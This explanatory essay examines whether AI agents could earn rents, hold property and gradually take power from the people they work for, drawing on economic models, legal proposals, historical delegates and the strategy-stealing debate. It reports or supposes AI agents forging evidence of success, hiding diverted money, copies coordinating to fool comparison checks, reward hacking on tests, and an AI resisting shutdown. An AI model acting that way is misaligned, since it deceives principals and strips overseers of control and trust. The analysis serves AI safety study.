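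Christiano replied that his scenario needs only ordinary rents, which make AI systems collectively richer and give people a competitor for power they used to hold alone. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless conflict follows. People might become wealthier every year and still lose most of their influence over the future. They would become poorer in absolute terms only if they fought with the AI systems or raced them for scarce resources. Christiano also said that the young monarch does lose when the king next door gets much smarter advisers. To keep up, the child has to defer to its own advisers on matters it can no longer follow.

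I think Hanson rebuts the claim he read in the post, since nothing in the economics suggests that rents alone would ruin people. The post's passages about extortion and theft made that reading natural. But his argument doesn't address the version Christiano defended, which depends on whether AI systems can save their rents and what they would do with them.

The two also disagreed about the effect of a gap in intelligence between principal and agent. Christiano said that in the usual models the principal is infinitely smart too, and that such a gap would work like a gap in information. Hanson replied that only some kinds of information cause trouble, chiefly information about the agent's ability and effort, and that smarter agents don't necessarily have more of it. He added that existing models with a less rational principal do not show huge extra rents.

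The worked example shows why this is hard to settle in the abstract. Greater ability could lower the rent by making careful work easier, or raise it by making careless work look better.

| Change to the example | Pay for success | Expected pay | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Careful work costs 2 instead of 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Careless work passes as a success with probability 0.6 | 20 | 16 | 12 |
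| Both | 10 | 8 | 6 |

With both changes the rent goes up by half, but with other numbers it would fall. The result depends on whether an agent's skill at doing the work grows faster than its skill at making poor work look good.

### What the economic models leave out

In February 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson assessed the dispute by reviewing the economic research and questioning several economists. They concluded that the models are consistent with AI agents earning rents, but do not cover whether those agents would later use the rents to gain influence or start a conflict. In an early version of their essay, they wrote that agents "will" earn some rent. They changed the word to "could" after a reader pointed to a standard model in which the rent is zero.

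According to Carlier and Davidson, an agent earns higher rents if it has private information, if the task is complex, if the principal can only roughly estimate the value of the work, or if few others could do the job. The first three conditions might apply to AI systems as they take on work that people find hard to check. The fourth might not, because a developer can easily copy and run an AI system, whereas training another human expert takes years. A principal who could hold an auction among many agents could choose the one with the smallest incentive problem.

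This effect is weaker than it appears. In the worked example, suppose a hundred copies of the agent compete for the job and one offers to do it for 7. The company should refuse, because at that price the copy would gain more by being careless. The other copies have the same incentive, so the auction can't find one that would work carefully for 7. An auction would help more if a different agent could do careful work at a cost of 2, or if bidders could put down a deposit.

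The company could instead give two copies the same job and compare their results, but this would fail if the copies coordinated their answers. Hanson's post lists uniqueness and ease of coordination among the traits that make agents harder to manage. Copies are less unique than human experts but may coordinate more easily, so it is unclear which would be harder to manage.

Carlier and Davidson's most serious complaint is that the research hardly covers the disputed case, in which the agent is much smarter than the principal. They searched extensively and asked several contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. The economist Takuro Yamashita told them that such models are possible, but that economists' questions have rarely called for them. Hanson had mentioned that Google Scholar listed 234,000 papers under "principal-agent". If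 only a few of them model a principal less capable than the agent, that number is poor evidence about how people would fare with AI systems much smarter than themselves.

Most models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. Suppose the agent in the worked example has a third option the company never thought of, forging the evidence of success at a cost of 1. The agent is then certain to collect 10 and keeps 9, while the company pays 10 for a job that failed. The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that such a model is easy to write down. He thought this might be why economists give it little attention, since the bad result follows immediately from assuming that the principal has missed an option. The model doesn't provide a way to estimate how likely a real principal is to miss one.

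Hanson objected that critics can say any theory rests on doubtful assumptions. He said that those who think unaware principals are a large part of real agency problems should build models that include them and show what this adds. That is a fair challenge, but the lack of such models supports his side no more than Christiano's.

This also assumes that somebody can enforce the contract. Carlier and Davidson thought the assumption would usually hold, because people would promptly notice that they could not hold AI systems to an agreement and would stop using them. One reader doubted, with some reason, that people would notice promptly, because an agent that planned to break its agreement only once would look reliable until it did.

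### Tests and models with language-model agents

In 2020 Carlier and Davidson knew of no economic work on rents earned by AI agents. By 2026 several papers had applied principal-agent models to language models, which now underlie most AI agents.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) explains why a supervisor may not know what an AI agent has done. Each agent works from its own limited window of text, which the supervisor does not automatically see. The numbers inside the model determine its behaviour, but nobody can easily interpret them. The agent's explanation of a decision may differ from the reasoning that produced it. Hidden information creates a rent only if the agent has something to gain by using it, so evidence about how agents respond to incentives is more telling.

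*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested this with a game. An agent could keep a sure reward of 0.35, or give it up and pay a fee to uncover a danger that threatened its partner's decision. Uncovering the danger was worth 1 to the team, and the agent received a share of that. A self-interested agent would help only if its share was at least 0.35 plus the fee. With a fee of 0.10, for example, it would need a 45% share.

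OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol switched almost exactly where the theory predicts, with an average error of 0.013 across nine fees. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra was off by 0.024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 paid to help in 97.9% of the cases where it stood to lose by doing so, even though it had worked out the payoffs correctly every time. Malenfant reports that its stated reasons sometimes included accepting the loss to keep the partner safe.

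If these results carried over to paid work, the company in the worked example would have to offer Sol the full 10 for careful work. It could offer Fable much less, and Fable might earn no rent at all. But Fable helped less often in the full game, where no scripted partner guaranteed that its help would succeed. It helped in 55.6% of episodes when there was no fee for helping, and in only 5.6% when the fee was 0.15. A model that earns no rent in one job might therefore require one in another. The rewards were also just numbers in a prompt, which no model could save or spend, so the experiment measured how models respond to payoffs and not how much they can keep.

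*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models an agent that secretly chooses which language model to use and how much text to let it process. In simulations calibrated to two standard benchmarks, simple learning algorithms played both principal and agent and settled on strategies consistent with the theory. The savings from using a cheaper model go to whoever pays the computing bill, which will normally be a provider.

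*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) comes closest to estimating what agents might take for themselves. In its model, firms give AI agents computing capacity, which each agent divides between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without solving the real problem. The agent's objective includes the firm's profit as well as its own score, so it diverts capacity until the score gained from one more unit no longer outweighs the expected profit lost.

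Markets limit the diversion. When agents do less useful work, firms want fewer employees to work alongside them, so wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to divert less. But Pinter also assumes that diversion raises the risk of a loss that reduces every firm's income but not the agents' scores. A higher risk makes honest work less rewarding by comparison, so the agents divert more.

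To quantify this, Pinter asked language models for plausible inputs. Under twelve sets of central values, agents would divert between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity. These figures are not measurements, and Pinter says the low diversion was largely built into the inputs. The language models also supplied 36 more detailed scenarios, two of which implied that the common loss had about a 68% and an 83% chance of occurring.

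Even 6.6% would not make these agents rich, because they convert diverted capacity into a test score, which they can't lend, invest or use to buy more computers. When Pinter extends the model over many years, households save and accumulate AI capacity, but the agents accumulate nothing.

A system that only chases a score, like the agent that broke into an exchange to pass its test, has no reason to save what it earns. Developers see similar score-chasing in current systems. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, these systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected answers to a test directly into their code or playing down problems, though this misalignment is still somewhat incoherent. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a hypothetical system closer to Christiano's worry, which would sacrifice reward to gain influence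 over the work AI does after release.

### How ordinary rents could add up

The following calculation illustrates Christiano's reply to Hanson. It is not a forecast.

Suppose all wealth grows at rate g a year and AI systems start with none. Each year they retain a share r of the new wealth that human holdings produce, and they reinvest all of it. Let s be the AI systems' share of total wealth. For every $1 of total wealth, human holdings come to 1 − s and produce g(1 − s) in new wealth, of which AI systems keep r·g(1 − s). Total wealth has meanwhile grown to 1 + g. The AI share therefore rises each year by

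r·g / (1 + g) × (1 − s)

| Share retained (r) | Growth (g) | Years until AI systems hold half |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | about 1,190 |
| 2% | 20% | about 208 |
| 2% | 100% | about 69 |
| 20% | 100% | under 7 |

At 3% growth, roughly the pace of the world economy today, ordinary rents would take longer to matter than most states have existed. Faster growth shortens that time only up to a point. If r is 2%, no more than 2% of the human share can change hands in any year, so AI systems need more than 34 years to reach half of all wealth, however fast wealth grows. The seven-year case requires both a high r and explosive growth.

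In that case people would own slightly less than half of all wealth after seven years but be about 61 times richer than at the start. Hanson could correctly say that people had gained enormously from their agents, and Christiano could correctly say that they had lost their majority share of wealth.

The result depends heavily on r, which applies to all new wealth from human holdings, including wealth that no AI system handled. If agents handled only a quarter of that new wealth, they would have to keep 8% of what they handled for r to reach 2%. The calculation also assumes that AI systems earn the same return as people and spend nothing, although a real system would have to pay for its own computing. Carlier and Davidson add that a system cannot carry its rents forward if people switch it off after each job.

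Adding up the holdings of all AI systems is also a questionable way to measure their influence. A million agents that each held a millionth of the AI share would not have the influence of a single owner of the whole share unless they coordinated. They would also need some way to hold property, either by legal right or because nobody could take it from them.

Above all, the calculation assumes that people never take anything back. Suppose that each year audits, taxes and replacements recover a fraction d of the AI share. The share then levels off at a/(a + d), where a is r·g/(1 + g), so it can pass half only if a is greater than d. With r at 2%, g at 20% and d at 5%, AI systems would never hold much more than 6% of total wealth. With r at 20%, g at 100% and the same d, they would end up with about 67%.

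The recovery rate would depend heavily on the form of the rent. It could be close to 100% for spare computing capacity on the principal's own machines, because the principal gets that back by switching the agent off. For untraceable money, it could be close to zero.

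## How an AI system could hold property or authority

An AI system can keep what it gains only if people respect its hold or cannot break it. It could have legal title, so that courts would treat it as the owner. It could have actual control, deciding what happens to the property regardless of who legally owns it. Or it could influence the people who hold title, so that they use their rights to serve its goals.

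The company has title to the $100 million in the trading account. The agent has some control in fact if it alone knows how to unwind the positions, and it has influence if the managers read only its reports and approve whatever it recommends. It holds its hidden $5 million through control in fact alone, because a court would return the money to the company once someone found it. An agent with enough influence might not need to hide anything, because it could persuade the board to spend $5 million on computers for the agent's use. That would not be theft, but the board could change its mind next year.

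### What the law allows

In the United States, an AI system is property, and *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes the consequences. An AI system cannot make an enforceable contract, so a customer can accept its work and refuse to pay. The system's owner can take anything it earns, break any promise to share the money, and delete the system if it disobeys. Corporations already own property, make contracts and sue people, so an entity does not have to be human to have legal rights.

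Several states have acted to keep AI systems from getting the same rights. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a report on these efforts, counts twelve states where legislators have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI systems legal personhood, declare that they are not conscious, or do something related. Four have passed, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. The Idaho, North Dakota and Utah laws prevent government bodies from recognising an AI system as a legal person, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*.

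A Tennessee bill excludes AI from the legal definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person". It passed the Senate 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reported that the governor signed it in April, but The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed it as pending in late June.

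The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and prohibit them from obtaining legal personhood. The bill would also deny them rights as a spouse, manager or property owner, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws*. Evans (2025), in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, reports that the sponsor wants to stop people and businesses from escaping blame by saying that the AI did it. In November, Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported that the state would probably pass no AI rules before the legislature's December deadline.

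For now, these laws mostly confirm the existing legal position. They suit the sponsor's aim, because a company that is liable for its agent's losses has little reason to object to owning the agent's profits. The Regulatory Review criticizes the laws because none of them has an expiry date or provides for a review of the science. They could therefore make it harder to give AI systems property rights later, although a legislature can repeal them.

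Laws that deny AI systems legal personhood do much less to stop them from controlling property than from owning it, since an agent doesn't need to be a legal person to use a password. Ohio's rule against AI managers comes closer to limiting control, because a manager has authority over other people's property. But a company could still appoint a human manager who signs whatever the agent proposes.

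### Ownerless companies and cryptocurrency wallets

If an AI system cannot own property, perhaps it could control a company that can. Legal scholars Shawn Bayern and Lynn LoPucki, cited in *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), have argued that software could run a legal entity under existing law.

In the usual proposal, an AI system controls property through a limited liability company, whose members can arrange its management almost however they like. A founder sets up the company and signs an agreement that the company will do whatever a certain program decides. The founder then resigns, leaving the company with no human members. The company still owns its bank account, and the program decides how to spend the money.

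This plan can fail in several ways. Many states dissolve a limited liability company that has had no members for 90 days. The founder could try to avoid this by setting up two companies that own each other, but a judge might refuse to accept a business with no human owners. An ordinary corporation would be harder to use because some states, such as Delaware, require directors to be natural persons. The company would also need a bank account, and banks have to check who their customers are.

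Wyoming and Tennessee partly accept management by software. They recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, which make decisions through a consensus algorithm, usually by counting members' votes. Tennessee's legislature has also voted to keep AI from being a legal person. That is compatible with letting software govern a company, because the company would be the legal person.

An AI system could hold money in a cryptocurrency wallet without needing a company or a bank. Anyone with the wallet's private key, a long secret number, can spend what is in it, and the network does not check who they are. An agent with the only copy of the key would control the money even if a court ruled that it belonged to someone else.

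But the agent has to store the key somewhere, and whoever runs the computer may be able to copy it. If a thief takes the money, the agent cannot sue. Arbel and colleagues expect an AI system without a recognised legal identity to have trouble buying computing capacity, because sellers would prefer customers they can hold to a contract.

The agent could pay a person to own things on its behalf, but that person could keep everything, since no court would enforce the agreement for the agent. A similar but friendlier arrangement already exists. Andy Ayrey created Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on social media, and controlled its wallet. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent the chatbot $50,000 in bitcoin. It then promoted a joke currency, and its holdings rose to more than $1 million on paper.

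### Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights

Salib and Goldstein want to give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, in order to make humans safer. Their argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

"AI Rights for Human Safety" begins with a game between humans and a fairly powerful AI system whose goals differ from ours. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone, and the humans' attack might simply be switching the system off. If neither attacks, each side gets 3,000 points. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other side gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and both end up worse off than if neither had.

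A treaty wouldn't solve the problem, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. An AI would also find it hard to trust a right not to be switched off. The right would benefit the AI at people's expense, so people would have a reason to withdraw it, especially if they expected the AI to become stronger.

Both sides gain from ordinary trade. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing capacity, and a court could enforce a bargain of that size. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each trade is worth 3 points to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side would have more than the 5,000 points it could have won by attacking at the start.

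This calculation gives a trade in ten years the same value as a trade today. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting the future would generally only increase the number of trades required. That is true if the discount is small. If each trade is worth a fraction d less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3/d in total, which exceeds 5,000 only when d is below 0.06%. With one trade a day, that is a discount of about 20% a year. An agent facing replacement next month would discount the future much more heavily, and no number of later trades would make peace worthwhile for it.

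The points are invented, so the 20% figure isn't a forecast. More valuable trades would allow a higher discount. But the example shows that property rights would do little to pacify an AI system that didn't expect to be around to use them.

Even in Salib and Goldstein's model, peace is not guaranteed, because if either side expects an attack, its best response is to attack as well. This is one reason Salib and Goldstein want to grant the rights early, while people could still dominate the AI systems and so have less to gain from sharing. Granting the rights then would be a sacrifice, which would show that people intended to cooperate.

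Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI system with property rights could get rich and use the money to take over. They argue that the risk depends on whether the system would gain more by attacking than by continuing to trade, and they think even a very powerful system could gain more from trade. War destroys property, and a system with extremely valuable things to do might still pay people to do other work, such as maintaining its servers, even if it could do that work better itself. Trade would lose this advantage if, for example, people and AI systems were competing for scarce energy and keeping people alive used too much of it.

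Under the proposal, the rights would also come with duties. AI systems could lose their property for improving themselves without human oversight, or for buying weapons or political influence. The penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the system become too powerful to govern, even if the violation had not yet hurt anyone.

The argument for giving AI systems property rights is mainly about keeping the peace, and peace is compatible with AI systems owning almost everything. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side therefore expects to get 40% by fighting and would prefer any deal that offers more. Now suppose the AI system's chance of winning rises to 90%. It expects 72% from a war and people expect 8%, so a deal that both sides prefer to war would leave people with between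 8% and 28%. Property rights might prevent the war, but the AI system's strength would still determine much of how resources are divided.

It is also unclear who would pay to create AI systems that can own property, since a developer that has spent billions of dollars on a model will normally want to own what the model earns. AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), a podcast interview, discusses whether companies could profitably make AI systems with rights.

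### Companies for AI systems to run

*How to Count AIs* proposes the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. A public registry would record its owners and let other businesses check the digital keys that its AI managers use. A manager with the main key could commit the company to any legal transaction and could give other AI systems narrower permissions, such as approving purchases up to $100.

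The main purpose of an A-corp is to establish who is responsible when something goes wrong. An AI agent can make seventeen copies of itself, hire other companies' agents and disappear within an hour. If every important action has to carry an A-corp's key, investigators can trace it to the human owners. Arbel and colleagues also want the AI managers to have a reason to behave well. An A-corp that harms someone loses money, so managers that need that money for their own goals will try to avoid causing harm.

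If the trading company moved its account into an A-corp, the A-corp would have title to the $100 million, the trading company would own the A-corp, and the agent would have the key. The agent could run the business for years without asking permission. But Arbel and colleagues note that an owner who disliked how the agent used the money could take everything out as dividends and close the A-corp. Power would therefore remain with the owner on the revocation and spending tests.

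An agent has little reason to protect money that its owner can remove tomorrow, which weakens the incentive that the proposal relies on. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners of a successful A-corp might pay their AI systems a salary by letting the systems use some of the assets for their own goals. A more secure salary would make fines a better deterrent, but it would also give the agent more power that its owner cannot take back.

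Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that successful A-corps would gather wealth and speed up the gradual disempowerment of humanity. They first reply that the profits from automating human work have to go somewhere, and under present law may well go to the few companies that develop and own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and pay the proceeds to people who lose their jobs, or to everyone. People would also keep the vote, and could ban AI systems from critical sectors or let an A-corp grow only if it had a good record.

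The comparison with present law is reasonable, because the absence of A-corps would not by itself spread the profits widely. The rest of the reply is weaker because it relies on voters and governments staying strong enough to tax and restrict rich companies run by AI, which the people who fear gradual disempowerment doubt. A-corps would have money to lobby against the tax. The duty not to buy political influence, which Salib and Goldstein propose for AI systems with rights, would help if someone could enforce it.

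### Delegates who took over from their principals

Many people in history who governed on a ruler's behalf eventually became rulers themselves, long after they had gained actual control.

The Merovingian kings of the Franks had a mayor of the palace, originally the head of the royal household. By the late seventh century, the mayors led armies, gave land to their supporters and controlled access to the king. But they couldn't simply take the crown. When the mayor Grimoald put his own son on a Frankish throne in the middle of that century, his enemies captured and killed him. Later mayors kept the kings and ruled in their name. Charles Martel was so secure that he left the throne empty for the last four years of his life. In 751, his son Pepin deposed the last Merovingian with the pope's support.

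The Mamluks of Egypt took power much faster. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought large numbers of these slave soldiers in the 1240s because he distrusted his other troops. He died in 1249, during a French invasion. His Mamluk regiment helped defeat the French, but his son Turanshah began giving the best positions to his own followers. The Mamluks killed Turanshah in May 1250, and Mamluk sultans then ruled Egypt until 1517.

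The freedmen who worked for the early Roman emperors never took the throne, although many were rich and influential. They were former slaves who managed the emperor's letters, petitions and accounts. Pallas, who ran the finances under the emperor Claudius, became one of the wealthiest men in Rome. Nero dismissed him in AD 55 and, according to Roman historians, later had him killed for his money. Palace freedmen helped murder Domitian in AD 96, but a senator, Nerva, became emperor.

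| Delegates | Command of force | Control of information | Cost of replacing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors of the palace | They led the army | High, since they controlled access to the king | High, since many nobles owed them land |
| Mamluks | They were the best part of the army | Limited | High, as Turanshah discovered |
| Imperial freedmen | None | High, since they handled letters and accounts | Low, since the emperor could appoint another freedman |

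The delegates who took power commanded soldiers and were hard to replace. Control of information doesn't explain why they took power and others didn't, because the freedmen had more of it than the Mamluks. The Praetorian Guard served the same emperors as the freedmen but had weapons. It made Claudius emperor in AD 41, and in 193 it murdered Emperor Pertinax and sold the throne to the highest bidder.

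Three cases are too few to prove a rule, and people remember delegates who overthrew a dynasty more easily than the thousands who did their jobs and retired. The comparison still helps identify what to look for in AI systems.

AI systems already have considerable control over information. For example, a manager who asks an agent to read ten thousand documents will usually see only its summary. AI systems have much less control over force. An agent that can break into other organisations' computers, as some did in 2026, can cause harm, but it has no army to defend the computers it runs on, so people can stop it by switching off the electricity.

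Stopping one AI agent and starting another is usually easy, but replacing every system that runs a country's payments, hospitals and power stations would be extremely difficult, particularly if the people who used to do the work had left. The new systems might also be copies of the old ones with the same goals, whereas Turanshah had followers of his own to appoint.

Today's AI agents are therefore closer to the freedmen than to the Mamluks. Giving them weapons, or making them too expensive to remove, would change that even if they became no more intelligent.

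### AI agents in charge of real money

In 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, let an AI agent run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic describes the shop as a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent was a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius. It chose the products, set the prices, managed the stock and dealt with customers, using web search, a notes tool and simulated email, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money*.

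In *Project Vend*, the instructions quoted by Willison told the agent that it owned a vending machine and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. Legally, the agent owned nothing. The money belonged to the companies running the experiment, which could stop the agent at any time.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* recounts how Claudius, the AI agent running the shop, lost money, had an identity crisis, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their value. The agent had wide discretion over the shop, but its customers could influence its decisions and did so to get things cheaply. An agent that is easy to persuade can lose its principal's money without gaining anything for itself.

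In the second phase, the organisers used newer models, gave Claudius software for keeping track of customers, and added machines in San Francisco, New York and London. The business became profitable, but legal problems and manipulation by customers continued. Anthropic concluded that there was still a wide gap between a capable agent and a "completely robust" one.

The change of models also shows how easily the organisers could replace the manager. They installed a more capable one and kept the business going. A human shopkeeper might have taken the customer list to a competitor, but Claudius did not have that option.

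In late 2025, a company called Nof1 ran a contest called Alpha Arena, in which it gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max made about 20%, and a DeepSeek model made a small profit. The other four lost money, including OpenAI's GPT-5, which lost more than half of its stake. Two weeks of trading in a volatile market is weak evidence of skill, and newer models have since replaced all six.

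Nof1 supplied the money and could end the contest, so even the winning AI system kept nothing. Neither trial gave the agent a share of the profits or a way to profit by resisting replacement. The trials tested whether AI systems could make money for someone else, but did not test how an agent would act if it could lose something of its own.

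## Whether people can use the same strategies as an unaligned AI

Suppose an AI agent gets away with $5 million that nobody can find or recover. People have lost very little so far. The loss becomes serious only if the agent can make its money grow faster than everyone else's for a long time. According to the strategy-stealing assumption, it can't, because people with similar resources can do whatever the agent does.

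Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, imagines a world where unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and people control 99%. He wants to show that people can expect to keep at least 99% of the influence over the long-run future. To show this, he assumes that for any strategy the AI could use to influence that future, a group of people of similar size has a matching strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence.

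Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later what to use it for. People need that freedom because they don't yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an AI that wants only paperclips has already decided. Since people need to keep up only in flexible influence, they have to match only the strategies that increase power. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* points out that an AI that turns all its money into paperclips has used up its 1% and poses no further threat to the other 99%. Many of the strategies that do increase power work for anyone. If the AI earns money by trading, an aligned AI can make the same trades and put the profits in a human's account.

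The term "stealing" comes from game theory, where a player "steals" a strategy by using one that would have worked for an opponent. It is slightly misleading here, because Christiano pictures people's own AI searching for strategies in the same way as the unaligned AI and finding equally good ones, without any spying.

### Taylor's theorem

The 99% figure comes from a result in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In a unit-sum game, the players divide a fixed total. The game is symmetric if swapping two players' actions swaps their shares, so nobody has an advantage because of who they are.

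Suppose the agent with $5 million competes against 99 human funds that also have $5 million each. Every fund uses the same strategy as the agent, including the same probabilities for any random choices. The agent and the funds are then interchangeable, so each of the 100 players has an expected share of 1% of the total, and the humans together have an expected share of 99%.

In general, for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the expected total. The members don't have to coordinate better than their opponent, since each human fund acts independently. That helps because a large coalition has more trouble keeping its plans secret than a small one.

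Someone with an expected share of 99% could still end up with nothing. If the game is a lottery with one winner, the agent with the other 1% has a 1% chance of taking everything.

The theorem also does not guarantee that every majority keeps its full share. Suppose five players start with $1 each and choose red or blue. Everyone in the larger group pays $1, and the smaller group divides the money. If two allies choose different colours, the other three do best by splitting two and one, but they still lose 50 cents in total. Their share of the money falls from 60% to 50%, which is exactly what the theorem guarantees them.

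A minority has no such protection. Taylor shows this with a game in which each player names a number, and those who name the most popular one share the total. A majority can secretly agree on a random number between 1 and 1,000 and take almost everything, because an outsider has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing it. Copying therefore helps people while they hold most of the resources, but it would no longer guarantee them even a proportional share if AI systems ever held the majority.

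The hardest condition to meet in practice is that the players are in similar situations. Taylor notes that the right way to gain resources depends on facts such as the agent's location. An "action" in her game therefore has to be a method for turning an agent's circumstances into a plan, and it isn't obvious how to infer that method from another agent's behaviour.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on Christiano's post, thought people with 99% of resources could do even better than the theorem implies, for instance by jointly shutting down the unaligned systems. He was less sure how the world would reach that position. In the scenarios he usually worries about, people deploy AI without solving alignment, and unaligned systems get most of the resources. A 99-to-1 split would make more sense if most developers succeeded and a few made mistakes, or if someone built an unaligned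 system on purpose.

### Where people and AI are not alike

Christiano considers the assumption a plausible default and lists eleven ways it could fail. He thinks the most important is that people might be able to build smart AI but not aligned AI. If every smart AI wants paperclips, building one is an excellent strategy for someone who wants paperclips but a terrible one for everybody else.

The example of the 99 funds shows why alignment has to come before copying the strategy. To keep up with the thief, each fund would need an equally clever agent. But if the new agents also hide money for themselves, the result is 99 more thieves. The funds could instead use weaker AI that they trust, but they would grow more slowly.

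Even with aligned AI, people may not understand a rival's strategy, or may understand it but be unable to carry it out. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives the example of a hedge fund whose competitor makes money from a machine-learning model. Knowing about the model doesn't help the fund if it has no engineers to build one. But with the competitor's code and data, the fund could run the same model without understanding it. Research into what happens inside AI systems might therefore give people strategies they could not have found by themselves.

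**People are easier to threaten or manipulate.** An AI that does what a person wants needs that person alive and thinking clearly. A paperclip-making AI could gain an advantage by threatening to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems people live on. Or it might avoid violence by changing what people want, since their aligned AI would then pursue the new wishes. Christiano notes that machines are vulnerable too, because they depend on complex infrastructure. Which side is more vulnerable would depend on whether an AI could keep power stations and chip factories running without human workers.

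**People have needs and scruples that the AI lacks.** They want to eat well and enjoy life now, while the AI can reinvest everything. Christiano expects this to give the AI only a one-time advantage. On his simplified view, people want some things for the present and others for the long-term future. If they spend the money meant for the present and invest all the rest, they can then compete with the AI on equal terms with what they invested. But if they also spend some of the returns each year, they fall further behind the AI each year.

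Laws can have a similar effect. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* observes that AI that defends people has to obey the law, while hostile AI can break it. The commenter Wei Dai suggested that an unaligned AI might deliberately choose a strategy involving so much suffering that decent people would refuse to copy it. Christiano was not sure this was possible.

**People may not try, or may fight each other.** In his replies to comments, Christiano was particularly worried that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Even if researchers knew how to align AI, many people might not bother to do it. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, adds that people may not trust well-behaved AI enough to let it defend them. Simple goals may also be easier to unite around, so a thousand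 copies of an AI that only wants to make paperclips could cooperate more easily than 99 groups of people who disagree about religion, borders and who should pay.

Some of the other failures Christiano describes matter less for whether people or AI systems hold power. For example, a sixteenth-century nobleman with firm views about the future could not make his great-grandchildren share them. His influence still passed to people, though their values differed from his.

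Taylor's theorem assumes a fixed total, but real conflicts can destroy what the two sides are fighting over. Suppose a reckless technology doubles its user's share of resources but has a 1% chance of killing everyone. An AI with 1% of the world's resources would raise its expected share to 1.98% by using it. If all 99 human groups did the same, they could not all double their shares, and the world's chance of surviving would fall to about 37% if the risks were independent.

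Christiano doesn't consider recklessness a big problem, because killing everyone deliberately is much easier than doing it by accident. But he agrees that anyone who wants an empty world has an advantage. An AI that cares little about survival can also threaten extinction to get concessions, and people can't make that threat as convincingly.

A contest also favours the attacker if they have to win only once. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* warns that winning in a single area could break the whole defence, if that area is sufficient for a takeover. If people had to defend ten such areas, and each defence independently had a 95% chance of holding, all ten would hold only about 60% of the time. Both this work and Byrnes's conclude that powerful aligned AI might not be enough to protect people.

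Most of these failures require the unaligned AI to do something drastic. Ordinary spending and disagreement do not, and they already exist, so they are better reasons to doubt that people would keep their full 99%, although they would probably erode it slowly.

### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai raised a problem that would remain even if people had well-behaved AI and wanted to compete. Christiano's approach to alignment relies on AI that respects its user's short-term wishes, including the wish to be able to correct it. Such an AI would also go along with the user's mistakes, while competing with unaligned systems that plan decades ahead at a superhuman level.

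Wei Dai compares this to playing chess against a superhuman AI. A player may see that the opponent is getting better positions but not know how to respond. Telling an AI assistant which squares to occupy won't help. The player would have to let the assistant choose every move with the sole aim of winning, which means giving up the short-term instructions that were supposed to keep it safe.

Christiano replied that by a short-term wish he means a wish to make money and remain in control of the company that makes it, or simply to acquire flexible influence, rather than something like "start a car company". An AI could use all its abilities to fulfil such a wish. Even if it knew nothing about its user's values, it could look for strategies that help with many different long-term goals, and so should do about as well as an unaligned AI.

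Wei Dai thought this changed the meaning of the term. In earlier writings, Christiano had described AI that pursued much narrower aims, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Wei Dai suspected that Christiano assumed narrow aims when arguing that the AI would be safe and broad ones when arguing that it could compete. Christiano answered that the narrow systems were only a step in training. He said the deployed AI would learn from an even smarter one, whose judgement about which resources matter would take into account everything an unaligned AI knew.

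He also explained that the AI should follow what users would want on reflection, which can differ from what they say. Wei Dai objected here too that the AI may resist its user's attempt to switch it off if it believes the user would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano accepted that such an AI need not always allow correction, but thought developers might want to require it to do so anyway, in case the AI was mistaken.

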